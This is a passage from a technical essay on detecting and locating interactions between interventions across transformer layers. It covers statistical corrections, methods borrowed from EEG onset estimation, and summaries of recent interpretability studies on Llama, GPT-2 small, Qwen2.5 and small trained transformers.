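The share can also rise without any new interaction. If D stays at length 2 while the main effects shrink from 5 to 1, the share rises from 2% to 33%. The share is also unreliable at positions that neither change has reached. The four vectors there differ only by numerical error, and if those errors are independent and equal in size, the expected share is about 1/3, the same as for an AND gate. An experimenter should therefore calculate the share only where the total variance is clearly above the noise, and plot the length of D beside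 it.

Additivity can be defined as a small interaction share. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) describes a hidden state as the sum of a global mean, a vector for the task and a vector for the current token. This description holds when the interaction between task and token is negligible, which again requires choosing a threshold for "negligible".

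### Testing many layers

If each of 32 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. Tests on neighbouring layers are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but an uncorrected search for the first significant layer will still often pick a layer before the interaction begins.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a cutoff of 0.16% for 32 layers. It is safe but wasteful when the layers are highly correlated. The maximum-statistic method takes the correlation into account:

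1. Flip the signs of whole prompt families at random, as for the noise floor, using the same sign for a family at every layer.
2. At each layer, divide the new average by its standard error and take the absolute value.
3. Record the largest result across all layers.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cutoff for every layer.

Using one sign for the whole curve preserves the relationship between layers. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography* similarly flipped the sign of each participant's entire recording.

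Finding an onset requires a correction with strong control of false positives. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, distinguishes this from weak control, which guarantees the 5% error rate only if there is no effect anywhere. Strong control also limits false positives at the points without an effect when other points have one. This matters for an onset because early layers may have no interaction when later layers have a large one. The maximum-statistic method provides strong control.

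The popular Benjamini–Hochberg method does not. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values and allows the k-th smallest of m to be as high as 0.05k/m. Suppose the last 24 of 32 layers have tiny p-values. The smallest p-value among the first eight layers then counts as significant if it is below 0.05 × 25/32 = 3.9%, compared with 0.16% if no layer had an interaction. Strong interactions in late layers therefore make false onsets in early layers more likely.

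### What EEG researchers found

Neuroscientists have studied this problem for longer, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, and its magnetic counterpart, MEG. They often test for a difference between two conditions at hundreds of time points to find out when it begins.

Their most common method is the cluster-based permutation test. It marks every time point where the difference passes a preliminary threshold, groups neighbouring marked points into clusters, and adds up the test statistics in each cluster. It then shuffles the condition labels many times and records the largest cluster sum each time. A cluster in the real data is significant if its sum exceeds 95% of those largest sums.

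Sassenhagen and Draschkow argue in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance* that a cluster-based permutation test does not justify treating the start of a significant cluster as the onset of the effect. The p-value applies to the whole cluster, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the conditions do not differ anywhere. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* therefore advises authors to report a significant difference between the conditions rather than a significant cluster between two times. Nalborczyk and Bürkner point out in *Precise temporal localisation of M/EEG effects with Bayesian generalised additive multilevel models* that a significant cluster establishes only that an effect exists somewhere within it. A longer cluster therefore locates the effect less precisely.

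The same applies to layers. If layers 5 to 32 form a significant cluster, the interaction might still begin at layer 9, with layers 5 to 8 included only because of noise.

Rousselet measured how far off the estimated onsets are. He simulated EEG recordings in which a signal started at 160 milliseconds, with 50 trials in each condition, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times.

| Method | Median delay (ms) | Onsets placed too early |
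|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate (Benjamini–Hochberg) | 22 | 32.3% |
| Change-point detection | 24 | 5.6% |
| Cluster test | 34 | 0.3% |
| Maximum statistic | 44 | 1.5% |

Every method typically detected the onset late, because a signal that grows gradually is hardest to detect at its start. Controlling the false discovery rate gave the smallest median delay but highly variable onsets. The cluster test did fairly well, although it has no formal justification. The maximum statistic was the latest because it strongly controls the family-wise error rate.

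Rousselet also objects that none of the significance-based methods tests an onset directly. An onset is a change from no effect to a lasting effect, and finding significance at one point but not at the previous one doesn't establish that change. In the invented table, layer 2 is significant and layer 1 is not, but their estimates differ by only 0.04 logits. The experimenter should calculate the increase from one layer to the next for each prompt and report an interval for that increase.

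Change-point detection finds where a curve's behaviour changes. It did well in the simulations, but it returns an onset even when no effect exists, so a separate test has to establish the effect first. It may also work poorly on a 12-layer network, which provides far fewer points than an EEG recording. Nalborczyk and Bürkner instead fit a smooth curve and calculate the odds that it is above zero at each moment. In their tests, this gave more accurate onsets than the conventional methods. But a single layer can create a large interaction, so a smooth curve could spread an abrupt onset over several layers.

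### Why more data gives an earlier onset

In Rousselet's simulations, raising the number of trials from 50 to 150 reduced the cluster test's median delay from 34 to 18 milliseconds. The signal began at the same time in both cases, but the additional data made its weak beginning detectable.

The invented table has the same property. A quarter as many prompts would double the width of each interval, and four times as many would halve it. If the estimates stayed the same, the first significant layer would be:

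| Number of prompts | First significant layer |
|---|---|
| A quarter as many | 3 |
| As in the table | 2 |
| Four times as many | 1 |

With enough prompts, a significance rule nearly always gives the earliest layer where the architecture allows an interaction. Two experiments with different sample sizes can therefore give different depths for the same network. If the interaction is stronger in one task than in another, it will also seem to start earlier there, even if the two curves have the same shape.

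A rule based on the smallest effect of interest works better because, with more data, it settles on the first layer where the true interaction stays above the cutoff. If the rule requires the whole interval to be above 0.20, more data can still move the chosen layer earlier, but no earlier than that layer.

### An interval for the depth itself

The depth of first interaction is an estimate, so it needs a measure of uncertainty separate from the intervals around the curve. The experimenter can get one by applying the rule to many bootstrap samples and recording how often it picks each layer.

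Under the smallest-effect rule in the invented example, layer 5 passes if its estimate is above 0.26, since its interval extends 0.06 on either side. If the estimates are normally distributed and the interval widths stay fixed, this happens in about 90% of samples, and the rule picks layer 6 in nearly all the others. A report could therefore give the depth as layer 5, with a 95% interval of layers 5 to 6. Samples in which the rule finds no onset should still be counted, because dropping them would make the depth look more certain than it is.

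Each resampling draw has to keep a prompt's whole curve together. Minor criticizes eye-tracking studies that resample separately at each time point, because this breaks the connection between neighbouring points. That method also keeps the same participants in every sample, so it can understate how much the result would change with new people. Minor resamples whole participants, and the equivalent here is to resample whole families of prompts.

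Bootstraps are known to fail for the minimum or maximum of a distribution, as Minor notes, and an onset is the minimum of the layers that pass. The procedure is therefore worth testing on simulated curves with a known onset, similar noise and the same number of layers as the real data. If the 95% interval contains the true onset in far fewer than 95% of the simulations, it is too narrow.

### Three different depths

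"The interaction is at layer 5" could mean that the interaction first passes a threshold there, that it is largest there, or that the model's output depends on the interaction present there. The first two can be read directly from the curve. In the invented example, the interaction first passes the threshold at layer 5 and is largest at layer 8. Finding where the output depends on the interaction requires another intervention.

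The subtraction test described earlier gives the depth of first interaction. The experimenter subtracts D at every position from the joint run's stream after a chosen layer and measures how much the output changes. Testing every layer takes one extra run per layer.

Subtracting D makes the stream exactly additive, so any interaction present after the next layer must come from that layer. We can therefore predict part of the result from the table's last column. Removing D after layer 7 leaves only the 0.01 that layer 8 creates, whereas removing it after layer 6 still allows layer 7 to create 0.32.

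A small effect therefore does not prove that the network ignores the interaction. It may have rebuilt the interaction from the two separate changes.

The result after the last layer is also uninformative, because subtracting D there always removes the whole interaction from the stream. Any interaction left at the output comes from the final normalization and the output scale. The curve is useful where the effect of the subtraction starts to rise. Finding that point requires a threshold too, such as half of I.

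Subtracting D can have a large effect just by damaging the model in general, so one control is to subtract a random vector of the same length. A more specific test is to change the interaction instead of removing it. Arora and colleagues added the difference between the average interaction vectors for two intervals of time, such as two months and six months. If the model uses the vector to represent the interval, its answer in this example should move four months later, which general damage would not cause. The answer did shift this way, and the size of the shift varied smoothly with the strength of the added vector.

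An interaction can also be present without being used, as with the pairs of months whose joint representation Llama barely needs. More generally, the size of a change in the residual stream is a poor indicator of its importance. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) approximated each layer with maps that process every token separately. The approximation pointed in almost the same direction as the full update, but where its error was larger, replacing the layer with it changed the predictions more. The rank correlation between the error and the change in predictions was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models, although only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. If most of a layer's update re-encodes existing information, D can change length and direction considerably while the layer creates little new interaction, which is a reason to calculate the fresh part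 separately.

### Task computation or generic curvature?

Any two large changes to a nonlinear network are likely to interact somewhere, so the experimenter needs to know how much of an interaction would occur anyway before linking it to a task.

The experimenter can repeat the sweep with random vectors of the same lengths as the real changes and use the 95th percentile of the resulting interactions at each layer as a baseline. This baseline can be too easy to exceed, because later layers may hardly respond to most random directions. Differences between activations on unrelated prompts provide a harder test, since the network normally produces and uses such differences.

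The measured depth depends on the strength of the interventions as well as on the network. If halving both interventions cut the interaction to a quarter, as it does for a product, the interaction in the invented example would be above 0.20 only at layers 7 and 8. For small changes, an interaction caused by generic curvature shrinks in the same way as one caused by a real multiplication, so scaling the interventions cannot distinguish the two, but it can reveal a threshold.

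Repeating the sweep with the normalization divisors frozen at their base-run values shows whether normalization accounts for where the interaction first appears. If the interaction at layers 1 to 4 disappears but the rise from layer 5 remains, the early interaction depended on changes in the length of the residual stream vector.

Arora and colleagues kept the three months in the prompt but removed the need to compare them, for example by asking only which month comes after the third one. The vectors for pairs of months were still neatly arranged by the interval between the two months, but accounted for little of the variance. The three-way interaction stayed close to zero. So an orderly pairwise interaction can arise just because related words occur together.

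Passing all four checks makes generic explanations of an interaction less likely, but it does not identify the mechanism. The interaction could still come from some other computation that the prompts happen to require.

### A precedent from reaction times

Psychologists have used interactions to infer hidden stages of processing since the 1960s. In *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (1969), Saul Sternberg proposed the additive-factors method. He assumed that a person completes a task in successive stages, so the reaction time is the sum of the stages' durations. If one factor lengthens only one stage and a second factor lengthens only another, together they increase the reaction time by the sum of their separate effects. If the effects interact, the two factors probably both influence at least one stage.

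In one of Sternberg's experiments, people saw a digit and either named it or said the next number up. He varied this response rule, whether a pattern obscured the digit, and how many digits could appear. The effects of obscuring the digit and changing the response rule were close to additive, which suggested that recognizing the digit and choosing the response are separate stages. The number of possible digits interacted with the response rule, which suggested that both affect the choice of response.

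Critics raised several objections:

- **A factor may change what a stage passes on.** If an obscured digit produces a poorer internal representation, later stages may slow down too, and two factors can interact without directly affecting the same stage. Sternberg had made it an assumption that factors change a stage's duration and not the quality of its output. He treated a shared stage as the most likely explanation of an interaction, not the only one.
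- **Stages may overlap.** In 1979, James McClelland analysed a "cascade" model in which each process continuously passes partial results to the next. Factors that affect different processes can interact in such a model, and additive effects do not require separate stages. Seth Roberts and Sternberg replied in 1993 that rival models should explain the whole distribution of reaction times as well as the averages. They argued that successive stages did this better in the experiments they examined.
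- **Additivity may be a failure to detect an interaction.** A small experiment can easily miss one. The best reply is to estimate the interaction precisely and to look for the same pattern across several experiments.
- **Additivity depends on the scale.** Effects that add in milliseconds do not add in log milliseconds. Sternberg's theory answers this objection, because it is durations that add.

The reply about scale also works for a transformer, whose layers add vectors to the residual stream, but the assumption about unchanged output fails. A layer affects later layers only through what it writes to the stream, so an intervention that changes one layer's output can change the input to every later layer. Two interventions can therefore interact at layer 20 even if one first affected attention at layer 3 and the other an MLP at layer 10. The interaction shows that some layer received the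 effects of both, but not that both first took effect in the same place.

Sternberg inferred the stages from total reaction time because he could not observe them separately. In a network, the experimenter can calculate D between any two layers, separate the fresh part, and subtract the interaction to see whether the output changes. These measurements replace much of the inference that made the additive-factors method controversial, although the experimenter still has to choose a threshold.

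## What have these measurements found in trained models?

Five recent studies measured interactions inside trained networks, and each used part of the layerwise 2×2 design. Two varied the input and tracked the interaction from layer to layer. The other three ran all four cells with internal interventions, but only at fixed places in the network.

### Calendar months in seven models

Arora and colleagues came closest to a full readout sweep. On their task of completing an interval between months, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right month first on 62.2% of prompts and in its top three on 85.4%. Most of the results use top-three accuracy, which would be 25% for uniform guessing among the twelve months.

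Arora and colleagues' grid of 12 × 12 × 12 prompts contains 66 × 66 = 4,356 ordinary 2×2 experiments on the first two months at each layer. Each experiment uses two values for the first month and two for the second, and averages the residual stream over all values of the third. Averaging removes every part that involves the third month, and the four-cell contrast then removes the parts that depend on a single month, leaving the interaction vector D for the first two months. Arora and colleagues summarize the whole grid instead, so their results do not depend on a choice of baseline months.

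Four kinds of evidence place the change from a two-month to a three-month representation at nearly the same depth.

| | First two months jointly | All three months jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance | Peaks at layer 15, falls from layers 17–18 | Rises sharply at layers 17–18 |
| Removing the part hurts accuracy | Most at layers 15–17 | From about layer 18 |
| Keeping only this part and the average vector preserves accuracy | Until about layer 17 | From about layer 18 |
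| Changing the part shifts the answer | Most at layers 15–17 | From layer 18 |

In the last two rows, the same parts can also preserve the answer or move it by a chosen number of months, so removing a part is unlikely to hurt accuracy only by damaging the model in general.

From layer 18, the model did better with only the average vector and the three-month part than it did unmodified. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other parts interfere with the computation in the last few layers. This explanation is plausible because the model has joint representations of the other two pairs of months but barely uses them. However, Arora and colleagues did not test which part causes the interference.

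They also measured how much of the interaction between the first two months depends only on the interval between them. They averaged the interaction vectors of all pairs with the same interval, then divided the mean squared length of these averages by that of the individual vectors. The result is 1 if the interval completely determines the vector, and about 0.09 on average if the vectors are random. For the three-month part of the interaction, they grouped the vectors by the correct answer instead, and random vectors would give about 0.008. The three-month result rose sharply at layers 17–18. It stayed near zero for prompts that replaced the months with fruits, and for prompts that listed three talks and only required the model to repeat the month of the second.

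At layer 15, the interaction vectors for the first two months had an average length of 7.4 when the months were the same, compared with 2.3 to 5.9 for the other intervals. The main results therefore leave out prompts with a repeated month. Repetition could also affect a 2×2 experiment if one of its four prompts repeats a word, because D would then include the model's response to the repetition.

The interaction vector for an interval also works outside the calendar. Arora and colleagues removed the two-month part from the stream and inserted the corresponding part from prompts about hours on a clock, which restored the lost accuracy. In the two Llama models, transfer from months to hours worked less well than from hours to months. The three-way parts transferred unreliably until the researchers rotated one domain's vectors to line up with the other's. The models therefore seem to represent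 an interval in a partly shared form and an answer in a more domain-specific form.

The study was repeated in six other models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. All seven models did the task with months, weekdays and musical notes. Only the two Llama models did it with hours, because the other models split numbers into single digits. In all 23 combinations of model and domain, removing the part for the first two items did damage in earlier layers than removing the three-way part, and removing the other two pairwise parts had little or no effect. The order is therefore well supported, but the sharpness of the change varies. In the Gemma models, the change is spread over several layers.

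Arora and colleagues cite separate work by Feucht and colleagues that traced addition on cyclic concepts in Llama-3.1-8B to a small set of MLP neurons at layer 18. This suggests that the MLP rather than attention creates much of the three-month interaction at that layer. Calculating D between the attention and MLP halves of the layer would test this directly.

Unlike the full design, the study varies words instead of patches and measures only the last token, so it would miss an interaction that first forms at one of the months' positions and reaches the last token later.

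### Attention heads in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched activations and measured all four cells on 1,000 prompt pairs, but did not sweep the layers. Their main experiment used the sentence about John and Mary. It paired each attention head with the rest of the model, and its corrupted prompts contained unrelated names. The table covers the 26 heads in the known circuit, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

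| Heads | Layers | I with the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that detect the repeated name and pass on its position | 0–6 | +0.07 to +1.06 |
| Four that use this information to steer attention away from that name | 7–8 | +0.38 to +1.24 |
| Three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output | 9–10 | −2.28 to −0.44 |
| Eight that earlier work labelled as backups | 9–11 | −0.37 to +0.18 |
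| Two that push towards the wrong name | 10–11 | +0.02 and +0.37 |

All 13 heads in layers 0 to 8 have positive interactions, so noising them has more effect than denoising them.

The name movers show the opposite pattern, and one of them, head 6 of layer 9, has a crossover interaction, meaning that its effect changes sign between corrupted and clean runs. Restoring this head in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 1.09, and corrupting it in a clean run also raises the difference, by 0.47.

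The circuit's three heads in the last layer have average interactions of only 0.002 to 0.021, although one of them changes the logit difference by more than 0.8. Only the last MLP and the final normalization come after these heads, so those two steps probably create little of the much larger interactions of earlier heads, at least on average across prompts.

### Which backup heads back up the name movers?

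A head that interacts negatively with the rest of the model matters more when everything else is corrupted, which might suggest that it is a backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by noising all three name movers together and measuring each backup head again. In the table, a head's effect is how much noising it lowers the logit difference, and "10.2" means head 2 of layer 10.

| Head | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers noised | I |
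|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 9.7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | −0.60 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.07 |

Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 behave like name movers and have negative interactions with the rest of the model, but they hardly respond to the loss of the name movers. Head 11.2 responds the most, changing from harmful to helpful, although its interaction with the rest of the model averages only 0.002. The second factor in that measurement changes every other part of the model at once, so opposite interactions can cancel. Finding a backup therefore requires ablating the specific components it might replace.

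The effect of the two heads that push towards the wrong name also depends on what else is active. Noising head 6 of layer 8, one of the four steering heads, halved the harm they did, from 1.25 to 0.62 for one and from 0.83 to 0.41 for the other. With all three name movers noised, the first head helped by 0.27 instead, so a head can be called harmful or helpful only for a particular state of the network.

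### How much of the early heads' work passes through the later ones?

The figures published by Vaidyanathan and colleagues allow a further calculation that they do not make. Each of the nine heads that handle the repeated name has a positive interaction with each of the four steering heads. If one of these early heads affected the output only through the four steering heads, along separate paths whose effects add, then noising one steering head would remove the share of the early head's effect that passes through it. The four interactions would therefore sum to the early head's whole effect.

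For eight of the nine early heads, the interactions sum to between 0.81 and 1.17 times the head's own effect. For the most influential one, head 5 of layer 5, the interactions sum to 1.01 and the effect is 1.08. The ninth head has a ratio of 2.1, but its effect is only 0.11. A simple chain, in which one patch erases the effect of another, would produce figures close to these. More complicated processing in the later heads could also produce them, because different nonlinear terms could add up to a similar total.

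### Whole circuits and compiled programs

The interaction between the circuit and the model's other 118 heads affects how researchers judge a circuit. Noising all the heads causes a smaller loss (3.68 logits) than noising the circuit alone (4.75), because the other heads improve performance when the circuit is intact and reduce it when the circuit is noised. A common test of faithfulness ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much performance changes. This test detects the other heads' positive effect but misses their negative effect, because it never ablates the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a similar finding by Shi and colleagues, who removed connections instead of heads.

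Interactions were negligible in 99 of 129 programs compiled with Tracr. Even in the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, 23 of the 26 circuit heads have average interactions of at least 0.067 logits in size. A patching method that assumes additivity could therefore pass a test on compiled models and fail on a trained one.

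### A head and an MLP in Qwen2.5

Khemais looked for interactions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is about ten times the size of GPT-2 small. Before running the model, Khemais chose four kinds of task, each with five sets of words. To pass, the model had to give different answers to the two prompts in each pair, with a margin of more than 1 logit for both. It passed with all five sets on the task of working out who gave an item to whom, three on a sentiment task, two on a task about the order of events, and none on a comparison of numbers.

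For each set, the search for a six-component circuit covered the model's 336 attention heads and 28 MLPs. One head in layer 25 appeared in all five circuits, and one in layer 19 appeared in four. The other 16 components each appeared in at most three circuits, and most appeared in only one.

Only three of the five circuits contained an MLP, so interactions between a head and an MLP could be measured only in those three. They were 12%, 33% and 7% of the combined separate effects.

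The direction of the interaction varied. For the two larger interactions, zeroing both components moved the output further than the sum of the separate effects. In both, the MLP comes before the head. If the head's response to the missing MLP were the only interaction, that response would have to offset part of the damage, and zeroing the head would remove the offset.

In the third case, the head is in layer 19 and the MLP is in layer 22. The joint loss was 0.117 logits smaller than the sum of the two separate losses. Partial erasure could explain this, because zeroing the MLP removes any effect the head has through it.

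Khemais looked for a rule that would predict the interaction's sign from the two separate effects and found none. The sign depends on how the layers in between transform the first change, and on how sensitive the second component is to the result. The separate effects on the output don't show either of these. Three cases are too few to test any rule, and each comes from a single prompt, so it is unknown how much the percentages vary between prompts.

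### Task and token in small transformers

Yan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sequences produced by hidden tasks. They ran a two-way analysis of variance at each layer, with the task as one factor and the current token as the other. If the two effects were additive, the task would shift the residual stream by the same vector whatever the current token was.

Two of the experiments used six-layer models, three tasks and six possible tokens. In one, each task was a biased die and the tokens were its rolls. In the other, each task was a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current token. The table shows the interaction's share of the variance between combinations of task and token, measured at the end of a long sequence.

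| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

The difference fits what each task requires. The next roll of a die does not depend on the current one, so once the model has identified the die, it does not need to combine that information with the current token. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next token depend on both the task and the current token, so the model has to combine them. The early layers represent the task and the token separately, and the interaction grows in layers closer to the output.

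A share of 51.2% is very large for this design, because the expected share would be 10/17, or 59%, if all 18 combinations had unrelated random vectors. By the last layer, the model therefore has something close to a separate vector for each combination.

In a third experiment, a 16-layer model learned linear regression from examples. Each task was a set of six weights, which the model had to multiply by six new inputs and sum. The interaction share was below 0.1% at layers 4 and 6, then rose to 4.0% at layer 10 and 11.7% at layer 14. Multiplication necessarily creates an interaction, but the answer is a single number and may occupy a small part of the residual stream.

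Yan and colleagues conclude that the additive description holds in most layers, and they limit their main claims to the middle of the network. This is reasonable for studying how a model represents a task, but it does not rule out interaction between task and token elsewhere in the network. For the Markov chains, a related additive model that also allows mixtures of tasks explained only 60% and 52% of the variance in the last two layers.

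An interaction share is informative only if the two factors account for most of the variation. In these three experiments they did, leaving at most 8.4% of the variance unexplained in any reported layer. In a fourth experiment, the hidden task was a string of balanced brackets mixed into random tokens. At positions where the model had to match a distant bracket, nearly all the variance remained unexplained even after accounting for the hidden string and the last three bracket characters. A two-way analysis with a short window would miss most of what the model represents at those positions.

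### Two changes to attention

*Emotion is not External Knowledge* (Tang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combined two ways of changing attention in models that identify the emotion in a text. The paper's own method, SIAB, uses activation patching on pairs of sentences that differ in one emotional word, such as a "delicious" or "rotten" cake, to find attention heads that respond to the difference. It then increases those heads' attention to the content words they already attend to most. The older method, PASTA, chooses heads by testing them on labelled examples and steers their attention towards a specified part of the text.

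The study tested three models on conversations with ten emotion labels and on Reddit comments with 27. It reports results for each method alone and for both together, which gives six complete 2×2 experiments. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives every emotion equal weight. The last column is calculated from the reported results.

| Model and texts | SIAB alone | PASTA alone | Both | I |
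|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, conversations | +7.67 | +8.11 | +12.51 | −3.27 |
| Gemma3-4B, comments | +3.28 | +4.64 | +6.58 | −1.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, conversations | +2.79 | +4.60 | +7.84 | +0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B, comments | +2.26 | +0.12 | +2.46 | +0.08 |
| LLaMA3-8B, conversations | +2.95 | +3.07 | +3.27 | −2.75 |
| LLaMA3-8B, comments | +3.25 | +1.75 | +5.78 | +0.78 |

Tang and colleagues describe the methods as additive in five of the six settings, because using both produced 79% to 116% of the sum of their separate gains. The exception was LLaMA3-8B on conversations, at 54%. But in absolute terms, the largest interaction in the table is for Gemma3-4B on conversations, which they count as additive. Its percentage is higher than LLaMA3-8B's only because each method alone gained much more.

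Expressing the combined gain as a percentage of the summed separate gains is especially misleading when one of those gains is close to zero or negative. When the measure is whether Qwen3-4B's top answer for a comment is correct, SIAB alone adds 1.37 points, PASTA alone subtracts 0.77, and the two together add 1.67. The combined gain is 278% of the 0.60-point sum, although the interaction is only 1.07 points. Changing the measure can also reverse the sign of the interaction, I. For Qwen3-4B on conversations, I is +0.45 in macro-F1 and −0.19 in accuracy.

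Scores like these can show a negative interaction even if the methods don't interfere with each other inside the model, because when both methods would correct the same answer, the combination can correct it only once. Comparing the logits of the candidate emotions in all four cells would separate this effect from an interaction in the network.

### Which results recur?

| Study | Factors | What the experimenter varied by layer |
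|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Months in the prompt | Readout, and removal of interaction vectors |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Patched heads, MLPs and groups of heads | Nothing |
| Khemais (Qwen2.5) | One head and one MLP, set to zero | Nothing |
| Yan and colleagues | Hidden task and current token | Readout |
| Tang and colleagues | Two changes to attention | Nothing |

None of these experiments patches two activations and then measures D across the later layers. Together, their results still support some conclusions better than any one study does.

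Both readout studies found that a model can hold two pieces of information almost additively for many layers before combining them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three-month interaction becomes large just past the middle of the network. In the Markov-chain model, the interaction between task and token becomes large in the second half. In both studies, the interaction stays small on tasks that do not require combining the two pieces of information, so it is unlikely that the late interactions are simply what any transformer produces at that depth. The exact layer varies between models, even for the same task.

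The sign of an interaction varies between heads in GPT-2 small, between prompts in Qwen2.5, and between models for the same two changes to attention. The size of an interaction also depends on the baseline, as the prompts with swapped names showed for GPT-2 small.

It is also unclear whether interactions depend on the distance between two interventions. Tang and colleagues say the result for LLaMA3-8B on conversations was poor because the two methods' heads lie in separate bands of layers. But the model, the texts and the chosen heads all differ between their settings, so distance is only one possible cause.

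In GPT-2, it is hard to tell whether the distance between heads affects how much they interact, because the early heads closer to the steering heads also have larger effects of their own. The four steering heads in layers 7 and 8 have an average interaction of 0.03 with the early heads in layers 0 to 2, and 0.13 with those in layers 3 to 6. Dividing each interaction by the early head's own effect gives averages of 0.24 and 0.30, and most of the remaining gap comes from one weak head. To isolate distance, an experimenter would have to move one intervention through the layers while adjusting its strength to keep its own effect constant.
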